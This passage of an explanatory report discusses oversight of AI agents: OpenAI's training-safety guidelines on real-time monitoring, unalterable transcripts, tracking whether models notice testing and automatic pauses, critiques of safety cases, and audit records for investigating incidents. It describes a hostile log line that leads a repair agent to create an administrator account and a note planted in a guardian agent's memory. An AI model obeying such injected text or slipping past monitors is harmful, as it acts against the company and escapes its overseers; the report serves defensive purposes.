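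The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should monitor agents in real time and miss little, keep transcripts that nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. A priority alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the run should also pause if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

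The guidelines cover only training, so the shop can't use them to decide when to trust a guardian it has bought, but it could adopt much of the procedure, including the veto and the automatic pause. OpenAI already has a way to enforce the use of the documents, since Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case linked to it in Control Room.

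The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but thinks even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would also help with measurement, because a company that records only successful attacks cannot calculate how many its guardian stopped.

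*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Approval would then depend on unprincipled judgment by people under pressure to continue, and they could approve a dangerous project. This is a strong objection to using safety cases to control the pace of AI development, which is the use the paper addresses.

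Westover's objection is weaker against a guardian that can only hold actions. The shop's argument does not depend on the model being safe, because ordinary software limits what an unsafe guardian can do. As the guardian gains powers, the argument depends more on its judgment, and the objection becomes harder to answer. A company that cannot make a convincing case for the fourth stage can leave its guardian at the third. Outside assessment should also make such cases more credible. OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine its monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

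### The records needed to reconstruct an action

After an incident, the shop needs to establish what happened, because a safety case only describes what should happen. Goli, an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, proposes five questions a company should be able to answer about any agent. The table applies them to the case where a hostile line in a log led the shop's repair agent to create an administrator account.

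| Question | What the shop's records should show |
|---|---|
| Who is the agent? | The repair agent's own identity, its credentials, its owner and who approved it |
| What could it do at the time? | That it had permission to create accounts when it acted |
| Why did the software allow this action? | The decision, the version of the policy and any human approval |
| What had the agent read? | The monitoring agent's report, and the visitor's text behind it |
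| Can staff stop it and reconstruct events? | One linked history of the job, and a tested way to cancel credentials and waiting actions |

Many companies could answer the first two questions from their existing access records, although those usually show an agent's current permissions rather than the ones it had last month. Answering the fourth would solve this case. Without a link from the report to the visitor's text, investigators would see two agents doing their jobs and might blame the repair agent's model.

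For the third question, Goli wants the policy software to make and record the decision, so that nobody has to rely on the model's explanation. A guardian can also give a written reason, but an attacker may have fooled the model that wrote it.

These links can also be followed in the other direction. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model's output so that they can undo the effects. Suppose the shop discovers on 20 March that an attacker planted a note in its guardian's memory on 3 March. It has to find and recheck every approval since 3 March that drew on the note. If the record holds only the guardian's refusals, the shop has to recheck 17 days of work by all 50 agents.

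Keeping full transcripts creates its own risks, because they contain customers' details and sometimes passwords, which makes them worth stealing. The Frontier Model Forum says companies need new ways to monitor long-running agents without compromising users' privacy. Goli would require more detailed records for more dangerous agents, so an agent that summarises public documents would keep much less than one that can move money. A guardian that can stop other agents should keep records as detailed as those of an agent that can move money, even if it never handles payments itself.
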